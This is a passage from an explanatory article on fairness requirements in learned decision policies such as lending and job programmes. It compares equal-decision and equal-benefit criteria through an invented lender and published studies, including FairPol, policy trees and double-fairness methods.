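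For example, at the 80% cut-off, the invented lender approves all the women who would repay and 71% of such men. It could satisfy equal opportunity by lending to all the low-income men, which would cost it 500. But it is cheaper to refuse about 121 low-income women at random, which costs 303 and lowers the women's rate to 71% as well. The women lose about 484 in total and no man gains anything, so the lender and the women are worse off than under the original decisions.

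If the lender loses 60 on each default, the same requirement has the opposite effect. The lender now approves only 27% of the women who would repay, and the cheapest way to reach the men's 71% is to approve about 179 low-income women. This costs the lender 89, or about 5% of its profit, and the women gain about 716. But if a default cost each borrower 60 instead of 30, these women would lose slightly on average, even though the rule is meant to help them. Whether equal opportunity helps or harms depends on the payoffs to the lender and the borrowers, which its formula doesn't include.

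Requiring approved women and men to repay at the same rate can lead a lender to approve a group's riskiest members and refuse its safest. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite a proof that the most profitable rule meeting this requirement does so when the required rate is below the group's average repayment rate.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think calibration is desirable but easy to abuse. A bank could estimate risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, and use the calibrated scores to refuse creditworthy people in poorer areas. The invented lender could similarly score men by income but give every woman the women's average, 87.5%. These scores are accurate on average for each gender. If a default costs the lender 80, the cut-off is 89%, so it approves high-income men, at 90%, and refuses every woman, including the 100 high-income women, who are the safest applicants.

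"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using gender if it helps, and then applying one cut-off to everybody. In the 2023 version, Corbett-Davies and colleagues generalize their objection to common fairness criteria. They prove that, for a college that values both academic preparation and diversity, these criteria almost always lead to a policy that is worse on both counts than another the college could have chosen. They advise designers to decide which results they want and aim for those directly.

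In an earlier study of pretrial release, Corbett-Davies and other colleagues found that demographic parity would lead to more violent crime and to the detention of more people who posed no danger. Beigang accepts this as a reason against demographic parity in criminal justice, but replies that it doesn't settle how a society should distribute loans or university places.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also acknowledge that the single cut-off has limits. Different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and this effect would not be counted in each loan's immediate costs and benefits. Their recommendation also depends on accurate estimates of risk, which a lender with discriminatory records may not have, especially if it has deleted gender from them.

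## Requiring equal decisions across groups

A lender can require its decisions to be equal across groups, regardless of who would repay. Researchers call this action fairness. Even when past decisions were discriminatory, the lender can use only the applications to check whether a new rule treats women and men equally, and it has applications for all 1,000 people, including the 420 it refused. Equal opportunity is harder to check because it compares people who would repay, and the lender doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. The missing repayment results still make it difficult to find the most profitable rule that satisfies action fairness.

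However, "equal decisions" can mean several things, and researchers use the name action fairness for at least three different requirements.

### Three requirements that share a name

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, require the same decision for people with the same features:

π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x).

Here π(a | s, x) is the probability that the rule makes decision a for an applicant of gender s with features x, and s′ is the other gender. A lender can meet this requirement by using a gender-blind rule, which leaves gender out. Bian and colleagues call the requirement "action-equal opportunity", but it differs from what Hardt and colleagues call "equal opportunity".

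Bearth and colleagues instead require decisions to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. For a lender that approves or refuses loans, this means women and men must have the same approval rate, which is demographic parity applied to decisions. The rule may use gender to achieve this, for example by setting separate cut-offs for women and men.

Frauen and colleagues formally require that a decision rule not use gender and that its approval probabilities be independent of gender. In their introduction, they describe a weaker requirement, that a woman and a man with the same academic subject should have the same chance of a student loan. Any gender-blind rule would meet this weaker requirement.

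The table shows the invented lender's most profitable rule under each requirement, assuming the lender knows the true repayment rates. Its files contain only two features, income and gender.

| Requirement | Women / men approved, default costs 40 | Profit per applicant | Women / men approved, default costs 60 | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 67% | 3.50 | 25% / 67% | 1.85 |
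| Gender-blind rule | 100% / 100% | 3.00 | 25% / 67% | 1.85 |
| Equal approval rates | 67% / 67% | 3.17 | 67% / 67% | 1.77 |
| Both | 100% / 100% | 3.00 | 100% / 100% | 0.20 |

Suppose a default costs the lender 40. The best gender-blind rule then approves everyone, because low-income applicants are slightly profitable as a group.

If the lender only has to equalize approval rates, it can earn more by using gender. It approves every high-income applicant, which gives men an approval rate of 67%, and then approves enough low-income women to give women the same rate. It refuses the other 133 low-income women, who are no riskier than the 167 it accepts. Refusing them lowers the lender's payoff by 333 and the women's by 533. No man gains from this, as with equal opportunity at the same payoffs.

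Requiring both leaves the lender almost no choice. Low incomes are much more common among the women, so any rule that treats the two income levels differently approves women and men at different rates. The lender therefore has to give everyone the same chance of approval, and its best option is to approve everyone.

If a default costs 60, the most profitable rule is already gender-blind, so requiring gender-blindness changes nothing, and women's approval rate stays at 25%. Requiring equal approval rates now helps women. The lender approves 167 low-income women and loses only 0.5 on each, which reduces its profit by less than 5%. Requiring both reduces profit by 89%, because the lender must also approve the low-income men and loses 7.5 on each.

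The lender loses so much under the combined requirement here because the only feature on file is strongly related to gender. If the files also recorded something that predicted repayment and was equally common among women and men at each income level, the lender could base its decisions on that. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much of the useful information in the files is unrelated to gender.

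The requirements also correct different amounts of past discrimination. A gender-blind rule prevents the lender from holding women to a stricter standard, but leaves any gap that comes from women's lower incomes. Requiring equal approval rates closes the whole gap, whatever caused it. Bearth and colleagues mention a compromise that requires equal rates only among people who are alike in "materially relevant" features, but somebody has to decide which features are relevant. If income counts as relevant, the lender that loses 60 on a default can go back to approving 25% of women and 67% of men.

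### FairPol: removing gender from the features

Real lenders use dozens of features, many of them weakly related to gender, and discarding all of those would waste a lot of information. Frauen and colleagues designed a two-step program called FairPol to keep what is useful in these features while removing what they reveal about gender.

In the first step, FairPol converts each applicant's features X into a short list of numbers called a representation, written Φ(X). This should help to predict the outcome Y but not the gender S. The program trains three neural networks together:

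- The representation network takes the features, without gender, and produces Φ(X).
- The outcome network predicts Y from Φ(X).
- The gender network predicts S from Φ(X).

The program trains the gender network to be as accurate as possible. It trains the other two networks to minimize

L_Y + γ·L_conf,

where L_Y is the average squared error in predicting the outcome and L_conf, the confusion loss, is lowest when the gender network is completely unsure. If the gender network gives an applicant a probability q of being a woman, her contribution to the confusion loss is

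−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q).

This is 0.69 when q is 50% and 1.20 when q is 90%. The weight γ sets how much predictive accuracy the program trades for hiding gender. The program updates the networks in turn, so when the gender network learns to use a new clue to gender in the representation, the next update of the representation network tends to remove that clue.

In the second step, a fourth network learns the policy. It takes Φ(X) and returns a probability of approval, and it is trained to maximize the policy value, as estimated by any of the three standard estimators. Although the estimators use gender, the lender can apply the finished policy without knowing an applicant's gender. At this stage, FairPol can also add a requirement about how the benefits are distributed between groups.

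The method only approximates the formal definition. A representation may seem free of gender just because the gender network was too weak to detect it, and a better network might. Another problem is that the outcome network learns from approved and refused applicants together without using the decision. Because a refusal earns the lender nothing, a feature that predicted past refusals also predicts low profit, and the representation may keep that feature even if it has nothing to do with repayment.

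### FairPol on simulated loans

Frauen and colleagues tested FairPol on 3,000 simulated loan applications, using 80% to learn the policies and 20% to evaluate them. Each applicant had two features. One, which could stand for a credit score, had the same distribution in both groups. The other, which could stand for income, ranged from −1 to 0 in one group and from 0 to 1 in the other.

In this simulation, income reveals an applicant's gender exactly, so a gender-blind rule could use income in place of gender and treat the groups as differently as a rule that uses gender directly. Even the most profitable unrestricted rule would count as gender-blind, so only the independence requirement has any effect.

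The table gives the results from the 2024 conference version of the paper, which multiplies the policy values by ten. The outcome is the lender's profit.

| Policy | Value, all applicants | Value, lower-income group | Value, higher-income group | Gap in approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 | 24 points |
| Best action-fair policy | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 0 points |
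| FairPol | 1.01 to 1.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.43 to 1.45 | about 2 points |

FairPol removed nearly all of the gap and earned almost as much as the best action-fair policy, which the researchers calculated from the true outcome functions. The choice of estimator made little difference. But the lender's profit from the lower-income group fell almost to zero, while its profit from the other group hardly changed. The best action-fair policy has the same effect, so the drop comes from the requirement rather than from a flaw in FairPol. The simulation measures only what the lender earned from the lower-income applicants, so it doesn't show whether they were worse off.

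The simulation includes discrimination, because belonging to the higher-income group directly raised an applicant's chance of past approval. In other respects, it is an easy test. The formula for past decisions gave every applicant at least a 12% chance of approval, so no kind of applicant is missing from the loan data. Past decisions also depended only on recorded features and chance, not on information that only loan officers had.

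In the main test, the program also had the true outcome and approval functions, which a lender would have to estimate. When the researchers repeated the test with estimated functions, weighting and the doubly robust method again reached 1.02, but regression averaged only 0.88 and varied much more between runs. With 1,000 applications instead of 3,000, the doubly robust version averaged only 0.93, and the approval gap averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 7. A lender with few records might therefore train FairPol once and get a policy much less fair than the average result.

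### FairPol on health insurance in Oregon

The real data came from Oregon, which in 2008 held a lottery to offer Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, to uninsured low-income adults. Frauen and colleagues used records on 24,646 people to learn who should get Medicaid if the aim is to reduce what people pay for medical care. The sensitive attribute was gender, and the features were age, language, past emergency visits, the week a person signed up and how many people signed up with them.

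Without a fairness requirement, the best policy had an estimated value of 0.137, where a higher value means lower costs. The action-fair version of FairPol reached 0.130, about 5% less, while the rank correlation between gender and the policy's recommendations fell from 0.129 to 0.015. The estimated value fell from 0.165 to 0.160 for women and slightly more for men, who already benefited less, from 0.101 to 0.093.

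A correlation near zero does not guarantee independence. A policy could give every woman a 50% chance of insurance, but guarantee it to half the men and deny it to the other half. The correlation would be zero, although the policy treats the groups differently. The policy values are also estimates from a statistical model.

More importantly, the Oregon data don't contain the kind of discrimination that FairPol is meant to correct. Oregon assigned the offers by lottery, so no official had favoured men or women. The decision that Frauen and colleagues analysed was whether a person signed up for Medicaid, which depended partly on the lottery and partly on the person's own choice. The test shows that FairPol can nearly remove the correlation between gender and decisions on real data with a modest loss in performance. The only discriminatory records in the paper are simulated, so how well FairPol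 works on real records from an organization that discriminated remains untested there.

### Ranking people within their own group

FairPol's decisions are hard to explain, because an applicant can't learn much from a list of numbers that a neural network produced. Bearth and colleagues developed a method that produces readable rules. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the result of each possible decision for each person, using all the features, including the sensitive ones.
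2. Replace each feature that the rule may use with the person's rank within their own group. A woman who earns more than 60% of women gets a rank of 0.6 for income, as does a man who earns more than 60% of men.
3. Use the ranks to learn a policy tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision. The program searches for the tree with the highest estimated value.
4. Convert the ranks in the tree back into ordinary units, separately for each group.

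If the tree approves people with an income rank above 0.6, for example, the final rule might approve women who earn more than 40,000 and men who earn more than 55,000. Each cut-off admits the top 40% of its group, which gives the equal approval rates the method aims for. Everyone can read the rule, but it isn't gender-blind, because a woman and a man who both earn 50,000 get different decisions. Whether a lender may legally use such a rule is a separate question.

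When a feature has few possible values, many people share a rank, so the program assigns each of them a random rank within the range they jointly occupy. At the invented lender, low-income women occupy the ranks from 0 to 0.75 and low-income men those from 0 to 0.33. A rule that approves everyone ranked above 0.33 accepts all the high-income applicants, none of the low-income men and five in nine of the low-income women, chosen at random. This is the rule in the table that approves 67% of each group and earns 3.17.

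Ranking applicants within each gender makes decisions independent of gender when they use only one feature. With several features, each rank is independent of gender on its own, but combinations of ranks can still differ between genders. Suppose a rule approves applicants whose income and length of credit history are both above the median for their gender. Half of the women and half of the men pass each test. If the same women pass both tests, the rule approves 50% of women. If the two features are unrelated among men, it approves only 25% of men.

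A lender could fix this by ranking each person's credit history only against people of the same gender with a similar income. But each additional feature divides the applicants into smaller groups, and Bearth and colleagues consider the necessary distributions very hard to estimate without strong assumptions. They rank each feature separately and recommend testing whether the resulting decisions are independent.

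### Job programmes in Switzerland

Bearth and colleagues tested their method on records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Caseworkers had assigned some of them to programmes such as vocational training, computer courses or help with job searches. The outcome was the number of months a person worked during the 31 months after the programme began. The sensitive attributes were gender and nationality, which together made four groups. The trees could use age, past earnings and whether a person had a degree.

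The table shows results for people whose records the algorithm did not learn from. Cramér's V measures how strongly the assignments are related to group membership, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The "best estimate" policies assign each person to the programme with the highest predicted result, without a readable rule.

| Policy | Average months worked | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
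| Caseworkers' assignments | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that uses gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without gender and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Fair tree | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Best estimate for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Best estimate, adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |

Leaving gender and nationality out of the tree removed less than half of the relationship, because age, earnings and degrees still differed between the groups. The fair tree, which also adjusted the estimated results by rank within each group, removed most of the rest without noticeably reducing employment.

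Bearth and colleagues correctly conclude that fairness required giving up relatively little, but the trees offered little gain to begin with. Sending everybody to a computer course achieves perfect equality, and the fair tree improves on it by only 0.01 months, or a few hours of work. Comparing the last two rows is more informative. Choosing the best programme for each person adds 0.30 months compared with the computer course, and adjusting for fairness reduces that gain by only 0.02 months. A lender could still lose much more from such an adjustment if, say, income strongly predicted repayment and was closely related to gender.

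The fair tree was also slightly less equal than the caseworkers' own assignments, although the two are hard to compare because the caseworkers had limited budgets and left about three quarters of people without a programme, while the learned policies gave everyone a place. The fair tree's assignments were still related to group membership by more than chance would explain. When Bearth and colleagues measured employment only in the second year or the final year, the adjusted trees' assignments came much closer to being independent of group membership. For both outcomes, a tree that excluded gender and nationality was less equal than one that included them. Deleting a sensitive attribute can therefore make decisions more unequal even when the estimates behind them are the same.

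Individual outcomes can also change when the average does not. Compared with the tree that left out gender and nationality, the fair tree made 577 people worse off and 595 better off, typically by one or two months of employment. The other 90% saw no change on average. Those affected in either direction were older and had lower past earnings than the rest, so the requirement mainly redistributed opportunities among people already in a weak position.

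### When equal decisions make little sense

Equal decisions are easiest to defend when the same decision helps both groups, even if it helps one more than the other. Bearth and colleagues give an example where it doesn't help both. If an employment office sent equal shares of native speakers and foreigners to courses in the local language, it would waste the native speakers' time and could keep them unemployed for longer.

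The same decision can also help one group and harm the other. Frauen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example about student loans. Men with high grades make up 40% of the students, and their salaries rise with a loan and stay the same without one. Women with high grades make up 10%, and their salaries fall with a loan and rise without one. Students of either gender with low grades do better without a loan. If a rise counts as 1 and a fall as −1, lending only to men with high grades gives both women and men an average outcome of 1.

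An action-fair rule can't make that distinction. The best such rule lends to everyone with high grades, because the gain to the men outweighs the harm to the smaller number of women. Men's average stays at 1 and women's falls to 0.

Even when a decision helps everyone, equal access doesn't guarantee equal results. Bian and colleagues describe a job training programme that admits people from two groups equally. If members of one group more often lack transport or have to care for relatives, fewer of them may finish the course and find work, and an audit of admissions wouldn't detect the problem.

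Frauen and colleagues recommend action fairness for choosing from a large pool, as in hiring and lending, and for cases where a refusal causes no immediate harm. The invented lender seems to fit this description, since a refused applicant is no worse off. But the argument also depends on how loans affect the people who get them. If a default cost the borrower 40 instead of 30, a loan would be worth 2.5 on average to a low-income woman and −2.5 to a low-income man. A gender-blind rule that approved everyone would cost low-income men 500 in total, and one that refused everyone with a low income would cost low-income women 750. Equal approval rates of 67% would spare the low-income men this loss, but 133 women would miss out on loans worth 333 in total.

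In that case, lending to all the women and only the high-income men would give every group the decision that is better for it on average, but would violate all three versions of action fairness. However, a lender would need good evidence before making such an exception. If borrowers lose 40 on a default, a loan is worthwhile only if they have at least an 80% chance of repaying it, and 60 past loans are too few to show that low-income women meet this threshold.

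## Requiring equal benefit across groups

Approving two groups at the same rate can still benefit one more than the other. When the invented lender approves 67% of women and 67% of men, men gain 4.0 per applicant and women 3.67, because most of the women it approves have low incomes and gain less from a loan. A fairness requirement can compare the groups' average outcomes instead of their approval rates, which Frauen and colleagues call value fairness and Bian and colleagues call outcome fairness.

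### Group values

The value of a policy for one group is the average outcome among that group's members if the policy decided every case:

V_s(π) = E[π·Y(1) + (1−π)·Y(0) | S = s].

The average covers everyone in the group who applies, including the people the policy refuses. Frauen and colleagues define two requirements on these group values. Envy-free fairness limits the gap between any two groups to a set amount α:

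|V_s(π) − V_s′(π)| ≤ α.

Max-min fairness requires the policy to make the lowest group value as high as possible. Equal benefit and max-min fairness both come from research on dividing resources, and max-min fairness draws on the philosopher John Rawls.

The table applies them to the invented lender, with Y as the borrower's gain (10 for a repaid loan, −30 for a default).

| Policy | Women's average benefit | Men's average benefit | Lender's profit per applicant |
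|---|---|---|---|
| Historical policy | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.15 |
| Most profitable policy | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.50 |
| Best policy with equal approval rates | 3.67 | 4.0 | 3.17 |
| Best policy with exactly equal benefit | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.25 |

Under the historical policy, women's average benefit was half that of men. The most profitable policy raises both averages and leaves women's 1.0 higher than men's. If the lender tolerates a gap of that size, it can use this policy unchanged.

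To close the gap completely, the lender would have to raise men's benefit or lower women's. It can't raise men's, because the only men it still refuses have low incomes and would gain nothing on average from a loan. So it has to refuse some women, and the cheapest way is to refuse 100 of those with low incomes, although each has an 85% chance of repaying. The women lose 400 in total, the lender loses 250, and no man gains anything, which philosophers call levelling down.

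Max-min fairness neither requires nor forbids the lender to refuse these women, because the lowest group value is 4.0 with or without the refusals and no policy can raise it.

FairPol, the program that strips information about gender from applicants' features before learning a policy, has a separate objective for each requirement. For envy-free fairness, it maximizes

V(π) − λ·|V_women(π) − V_men(π)|,

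and for max-min fairness it maximizes the smaller of V_women(π) and V_men(π). In both cases it uses estimated values.

The penalty λ is not a direct substitute for the limit α. Suppose the invented lender used this objective, with the borrower's gain as Y, and could set different rules for women and men. Refusing one low-income woman would lower the overall average by 0.004 and narrow the gap by 0.01, so a refusal is worthwhile only if λ is above 0.4, which is women's share of the applicants. Below that value the program changes nothing, and above it the program refuses low-income women until the gap reaches zero. A lender that wanted a gap of 0.5 couldn't rely on any value of λ to produce it.

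### When max-min fairness changes nothing

Frauen and colleagues prove that if a policy may use gender, the best unrestricted policy is already max-min fair. A lender that can set separate rules for women and men can give each group the rule that maximizes that group's value. This also maximizes the overall value, which is a weighted average of the two group values. No other policy can do better for either group, so none can raise the lowest group value. Frauen and colleagues conclude that max-min fairness is useful only in combination with action fairness.

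That conclusion depends on the lender being able to approve as many people as it likes. Suppose it has money for only 500 loans and wants to maximize borrowers' total benefit. It lends to everyone with a high income, which gives women an average benefit of 2.0 and men 4.0. Max-min fairness now changes the policy. The lender moves 100 loans from high-income men to low-income women, so equalizing the averages at 3.0 helps women, the group that was behind. Borrowers' total benefit falls from 3,200 to 3,000, and the lender's profit falls from 2,750 to 2,500.

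The proof also assumes that the policy maximizes the outcome the groups share. A lender that maximizes its own profit has no particular reason to give either group of borrowers the highest possible benefit.

Under action fairness, a single rule covers both groups, so a change that helps one can hurt the other. In the earlier case where a default costs the borrower 40, loans help low-income women on average but hurt low-income men. A gender-blind lender approves everyone with a high income and must choose what share of low-income applicants to approve. Each additional approval tends to raise women's average benefit and lower men's. The worse-off group's average benefit is highest when the lender approves 54% of low-income applicants, which gives both groups 2.88.

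The two averages are equal here for a general reason. If one group were behind and the lender could still change some decisions in that group's favour, a small change would raise the lowest group value, so the rule couldn't have been max-min fair. Under action fairness, then, a max-min rule normally has no gap, and the best rule with no gap is also max-min fair. (The proof uses only the gender-blind part of Frauen and colleagues' definition of action fairness.)

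The exception is when the group that is behind can't be made better off. If a default costs the borrower 30, as in the table, a gender-blind rule that approves everyone gives women an average benefit of 5.0 and men 4.0. Men can't do better, so the rule is max-min fair despite the gap. Envy-free fairness with α = 0 would require the lender to refuse a third of low-income applicants, which would lower women's average to 4.0 without changing men's.

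A gender-blind rule that gives women and men equal value can also leave both groups worse off. When a default costs the borrower 40, a lender that used gender could approve all the women and only the high-income men. Women would then get 3.75 and men 3.33, compared with 2.88 for each group under the gender-blind rule.

### Whose benefit counts

The definition of a group value doesn't specify whose outcome Y is. In the loan simulation by Frauen and colleagues, Y is the lender's profit, so value fairness means that the lender earns the same amount per applicant from each group, which is a poor measure of how well the applicants do.

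For example, the invented lender's most profitable policy earns 3.75 per woman and 3.33 per man. To make these equal, the lender has to give up a profit of 167 on loans to women, which it could do by refusing either 67 women with low incomes or 22 with high incomes. The women would lose 267 in total under one option and 178 under the other, but a requirement based on profit doesn't account for this difference.

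Profit can even rise because borrowers do worse. In the earlier example of unequal terms, the lender charged low-income women more, and they repaid as often as before. If it approved all the women on those terms, its profit per woman would rise from 3.75 to 5.03, while the women's average benefit would fall from 5.0 to 3.7. Measured by profit, the women's group value would improve.

How much borrowers benefit is a better measure of fairness to them, but lenders rarely have data on it. A lender's files show whether a customer repaid, but not whether the loan paid for a course that led to a better job. The lender has to assume payoffs, as in the table, or follow up with customers later.

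The estimates can also be imprecise. With only 60 past loans to low-income women, the 95% confidence interval for women's average benefit under the most profitable policy is 2.3 to 7.7, even if the lender knows everything else exactly. Men's average benefit is 4.0, so the lender can't tell which group benefits more. It might refuse 100 women to close a gap when the true gap is in the opposite direction. Approval rates don't have this problem. Frauen and colleagues prove limits on how far FairPol's estimates can be from the true values, which loosen as the smallest group's share of the data falls.

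A designer must also decide whether to compare outcomes or gains. In lending, the choice makes no difference if a refusal is worth zero to everyone. But suppose a training course adds 300 a month to anyone's earnings, and without it women earn 2,000 and men 2,500. Admitting equal shares of women and men makes the average gains equal. To bring average earnings as close together as possible, the course would have to admit all the women and none of the men, and the women would still earn 200 less. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) compares gains and counts a policy as fair if it improves both groups' qualifications by the same amount.

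Any group average can hide what happens to people within the group. When the invented lender equalizes benefits, the only borrowers who lose are women with low incomes, who already gained less from loans. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a method by Fan, Qi and Xu that doesn't use groups. It maximizes the average benefit of the worst-off part of the population, such as the worst-off tenth. If that part includes everyone, the method maximizes the ordinary average, and it approaches max-min fairness between individuals as the part shrinks.

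### FairPol's results with value fairness

Frauen and colleagues tested both kinds of value fairness, together with action fairness, on their simulated loans. The outcome is the lender's profit, and the ranges cover the three estimators.

| Policy | Value, all applicants | Value, lower-income group | Value, higher-income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| FairPol, action fairness only | 1.01 to 1.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.43 to 1.45 |
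| FairPol, with envy-free fairness | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.32 to 0.61 | 0.99 to 1.11 |
| FairPol, with max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Action fairness alone nearly wiped out the profit from the lower-income group, and adding max-min fairness restored it. But the unrestricted policy already earned 0.74 from that group. Compared with the unrestricted policy, combining action fairness and max-min fairness left the lower-income group's value unchanged and halved the other group's. Frauen and colleagues write that the max-min policy has a better worst case than the unrestricted one, but their table shows 0.73 for the max-min policy and 0.74 for the unrestricted one, and their proof rules out any real improvement.

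The envy-free results depended heavily on the estimator. With the same penalty, λ = 0.5, the gap between the groups was 0.38 when FairPol used outcome regression and 0.75 or more when it used either of the other methods. The overall value hardly differed. A lender that chose λ based on one estimator's results and then used another estimator could therefore get a much larger gap than it expected.

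In the Oregon insurance data, the group values measured reductions in medical costs, which benefit the people concerned. Adding max-min fairness to action fairness raised the value for men, who benefited less, from 0.093 to 0.100 and lowered the value for women from 0.160 to 0.157. As before, the group that benefited less regained nearly all of what it had lost under action fairness, but did not exceed its 0.101 under the unrestricted policy. The differences for men are small compared with the variation between runs. Adding envy-free fairness with λ = 0.3 to action fairness changed none of the values, probably because the penalty was too weak.

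### Fair decisions and fair outcomes together

To avoid confusing the lender's profit with the borrower's benefit, Bian and colleagues give each case two outcomes. R⁽¹⁾ is the reward the decision-maker wants to maximize, such as revenue, and R⁽²⁾ is the outcome the groups should share fairly, such as customers' welfare. A policy can then maximize R⁽¹⁾ subject to fairness in R⁽²⁾.

Bian and colleagues' main definition of outcome fairness compares women and men with the same features, not whole groups. The function f(s, x, a) is the average R⁽²⁾ among people of gender s with features x who receive decision a. A lender can give women with a given income any average benefit between f for refusal and f for approval by choosing how often to approve them, and the same is true of men. The conditions that Bian and colleagues derive for an outcome-fair policy amount to requiring that the women's range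 and the men's range overlap for every set of features.

Requiring equal benefit at each income level can leave women worse off than the old discriminatory policy did. At the invented lender, low-income men gain nothing from a loan on average, so low-income women must gain nothing on average too, and the lender has to refuse them all. At high incomes, a loan is worth 8 to a woman and 6 to a man, so if the lender approves all the men, it can approve only three quarters of the women. Women and men with the same income now get the same average benefit, but women as a whole get 1.5, compared with 4.0 for men and the 1.8 women got under the old policy.

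A doubly fair policy must also approve women and men with the same features equally often. Bian and colleagues show that such a policy exists only if neither group is ahead under both decisions. Let d₁ be how much better women do than men after an approval, and d₀ how much better men do than women after a refusal. The doubly fair approval probability is

π(x) = d₀ / (d₀ + d₁).

Suppose approved women each gain 2 more than approved men, but refused men end up 1 better off than refused women because they can borrow from relatives more easily. Approving a third of each group then makes the average benefits equal, because ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1. If refusal is worth the same to both groups but approval is not, as at the invented lender, d₀ is zero and the only doubly fair policy is to refuse everyone.

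Often no policy meets both requirements exactly, so Bian and colleagues measure how far a policy is from meeting each. Δ₁ is the average squared difference between the approval probabilities for women and men with the same features, and Δ₂ is the same for their expected outcomes. The program looks for policies on which neither measure can improve without worsening the other, and picks the one with the highest reward:

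1. Choose a weight α between 0 and 1, and find the policies that make the larger of α·Δ₁ and (1−α)·Δ₂ as small as possible.
2. Among those, keep the policies with the lowest Δ₁ + Δ₂.
3. Among what remains, find the policy with the highest estimated reward.
4. Repeat for a range of weights, and return the policy with the highest reward overall.

Steps 1 and 2 allow a small tolerance, because the program works with estimates.

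Minimizing a weighted sum of Δ₁ and Δ₂ would be simpler but could miss good compromises. Suppose three policies have (Δ₁, Δ₂) values of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). Whatever the weights, one of the first two policies has a weighted average of 5 or less, while the third always has 6, so minimizing a weighted sum never selects the third. Minimizing the larger of the two measures, with equal weights, does.

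The program gives fairness strict priority over reward, so the tolerance is very important. If a doubly fair policy exists, it is the only one that passes steps 1 and 2. Without any tolerance, the invented lender's policy would be to refuse everyone and earn nothing.

Bian and colleagues tested the method on 18,276 Belgian car insurance records and on 335 finalists for a North American entrepreneurship training programme, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The insurance decision was whether to class a driver as high-risk. The programme decision was whether to admit a finalist, and the outcome was whether that person then worked in a start-up. They capped admissions at 179 because the best policy would otherwise have admitted everyone.

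| Policy | Insurance: reward | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Training: reward | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Fair decisions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The combined method greatly reduced both kinds of unfairness in the insurance data and lowered reward by about 8%. In the training data it lost almost no reward, but its policy was less fair on both measures than the policy that considered only decisions. A strict version of the program would presumably have rejected that policy, so its high reward seems to come from the tolerance.

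Neither application tests the separation of the two outcomes. In the insurance data, customers' welfare is the insurer's reward with the sign reversed, so a gap in one is always an equal gap in the other. In the training data, the two outcomes are identical. The insurance records contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues created them with a formula. That formula leaves out the driver's risk class, so classing a woman as high-risk wouldn't change what she pays in their data.

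### Ruling out policies that hurt one group for nothing

Another way to combine fairness with benefit is to exclude levelling down from the start. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, begin with the medical principle "first do no harm". They discard a policy if another one would make one group better off without making the other worse off. They then choose the least unfair of the remaining policies, which form the Pareto frontier.

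The user can measure unfairness as the gap in approval rates, the gap in average benefit, or how much people could gain by misstating their gender. Another option is a counterfactual measure of envy, based on whether members of one group would do better with the other group's features and treatment. This differs from FairPol's envy-free fairness, which only compares averages.

To find the frontier, Viviano and Bradic use the average gain W from being treated instead of untreated, and maximize

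α·W_women(π) + (1−α)·W_men(π)

for different weights α between 0 and 1. A policy that maximizes the total gain weights each group by its size, which gives little weight to a small minority. Here, the choice of the least unfair policy settles the weights. With 1,000 records, the program tries about 32 weights and calculates the highest weighted gain possible for each. It then searches for the least unfair policy that comes close to the maximum for at least one weight. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a lender needs about four times as many to halve it.

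If the hypothetical lender can make unlimited loans, every policy on the frontier gives women a benefit of 5.0 and men 4.0. This excludes the policy that refused 100 women so that both groups got 4.0, and also the policy of refusing everyone, which gives both groups zero. The lender can still choose whether to approve low-income men, who gain nothing on average either way. If it measures unfairness by approval rates, it approves them too, and its profit falls from 3.50 to 3.00.

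When the lender has money for only 500 loans, the frontier runs from a policy that gives women an average benefit of 2.0 and men 4.0 to one that gives women 5.0 and men 1.0. Moving one loan from a high-income man to a low-income woman raises women's average by 0.01 and lowers men's by the same amount. The least unfair policy by average benefit gives both groups 3.0.

Viviano and Bradic applied their method to an entrepreneurship programme with at most 150 places. Bian and colleagues later used the same programme. The figures are the estimated shares of women and men who would work in a start-up afterwards.

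| Policy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit, gender allowed | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest total benefit, gender not allowed | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Gender not allowed, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Least unfair policy on the frontier, by admission rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

Both groups do worse under the policy in the third row, which has two fairness requirements, than under the policy in the first row, which has none. This supports the argument that fairness requirements can harm the people they are meant to protect. But the first policy isn't available if the law forbids the use of gender. Viviano and Bradic allow for this by removing unlawful policies before they look for the frontier.

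The last row shows how much depends on the measure of unfairness. This policy has the smallest gap in admission rates of any on the frontier, but its gap in results is 22.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for the policy that simply left out gender. Women were already ahead under the policy with the highest total benefit, so the "fairest" policy widened the gap in results. The application includes no policy chosen to minimize that gap. When the researchers used interview scores and school rank instead of the original features, the least unfair policy by admission rates gave the same results as the one with the highest total benefit. All these figures are rough because the data include only about 89 women.

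### Pollution controls and poor communities

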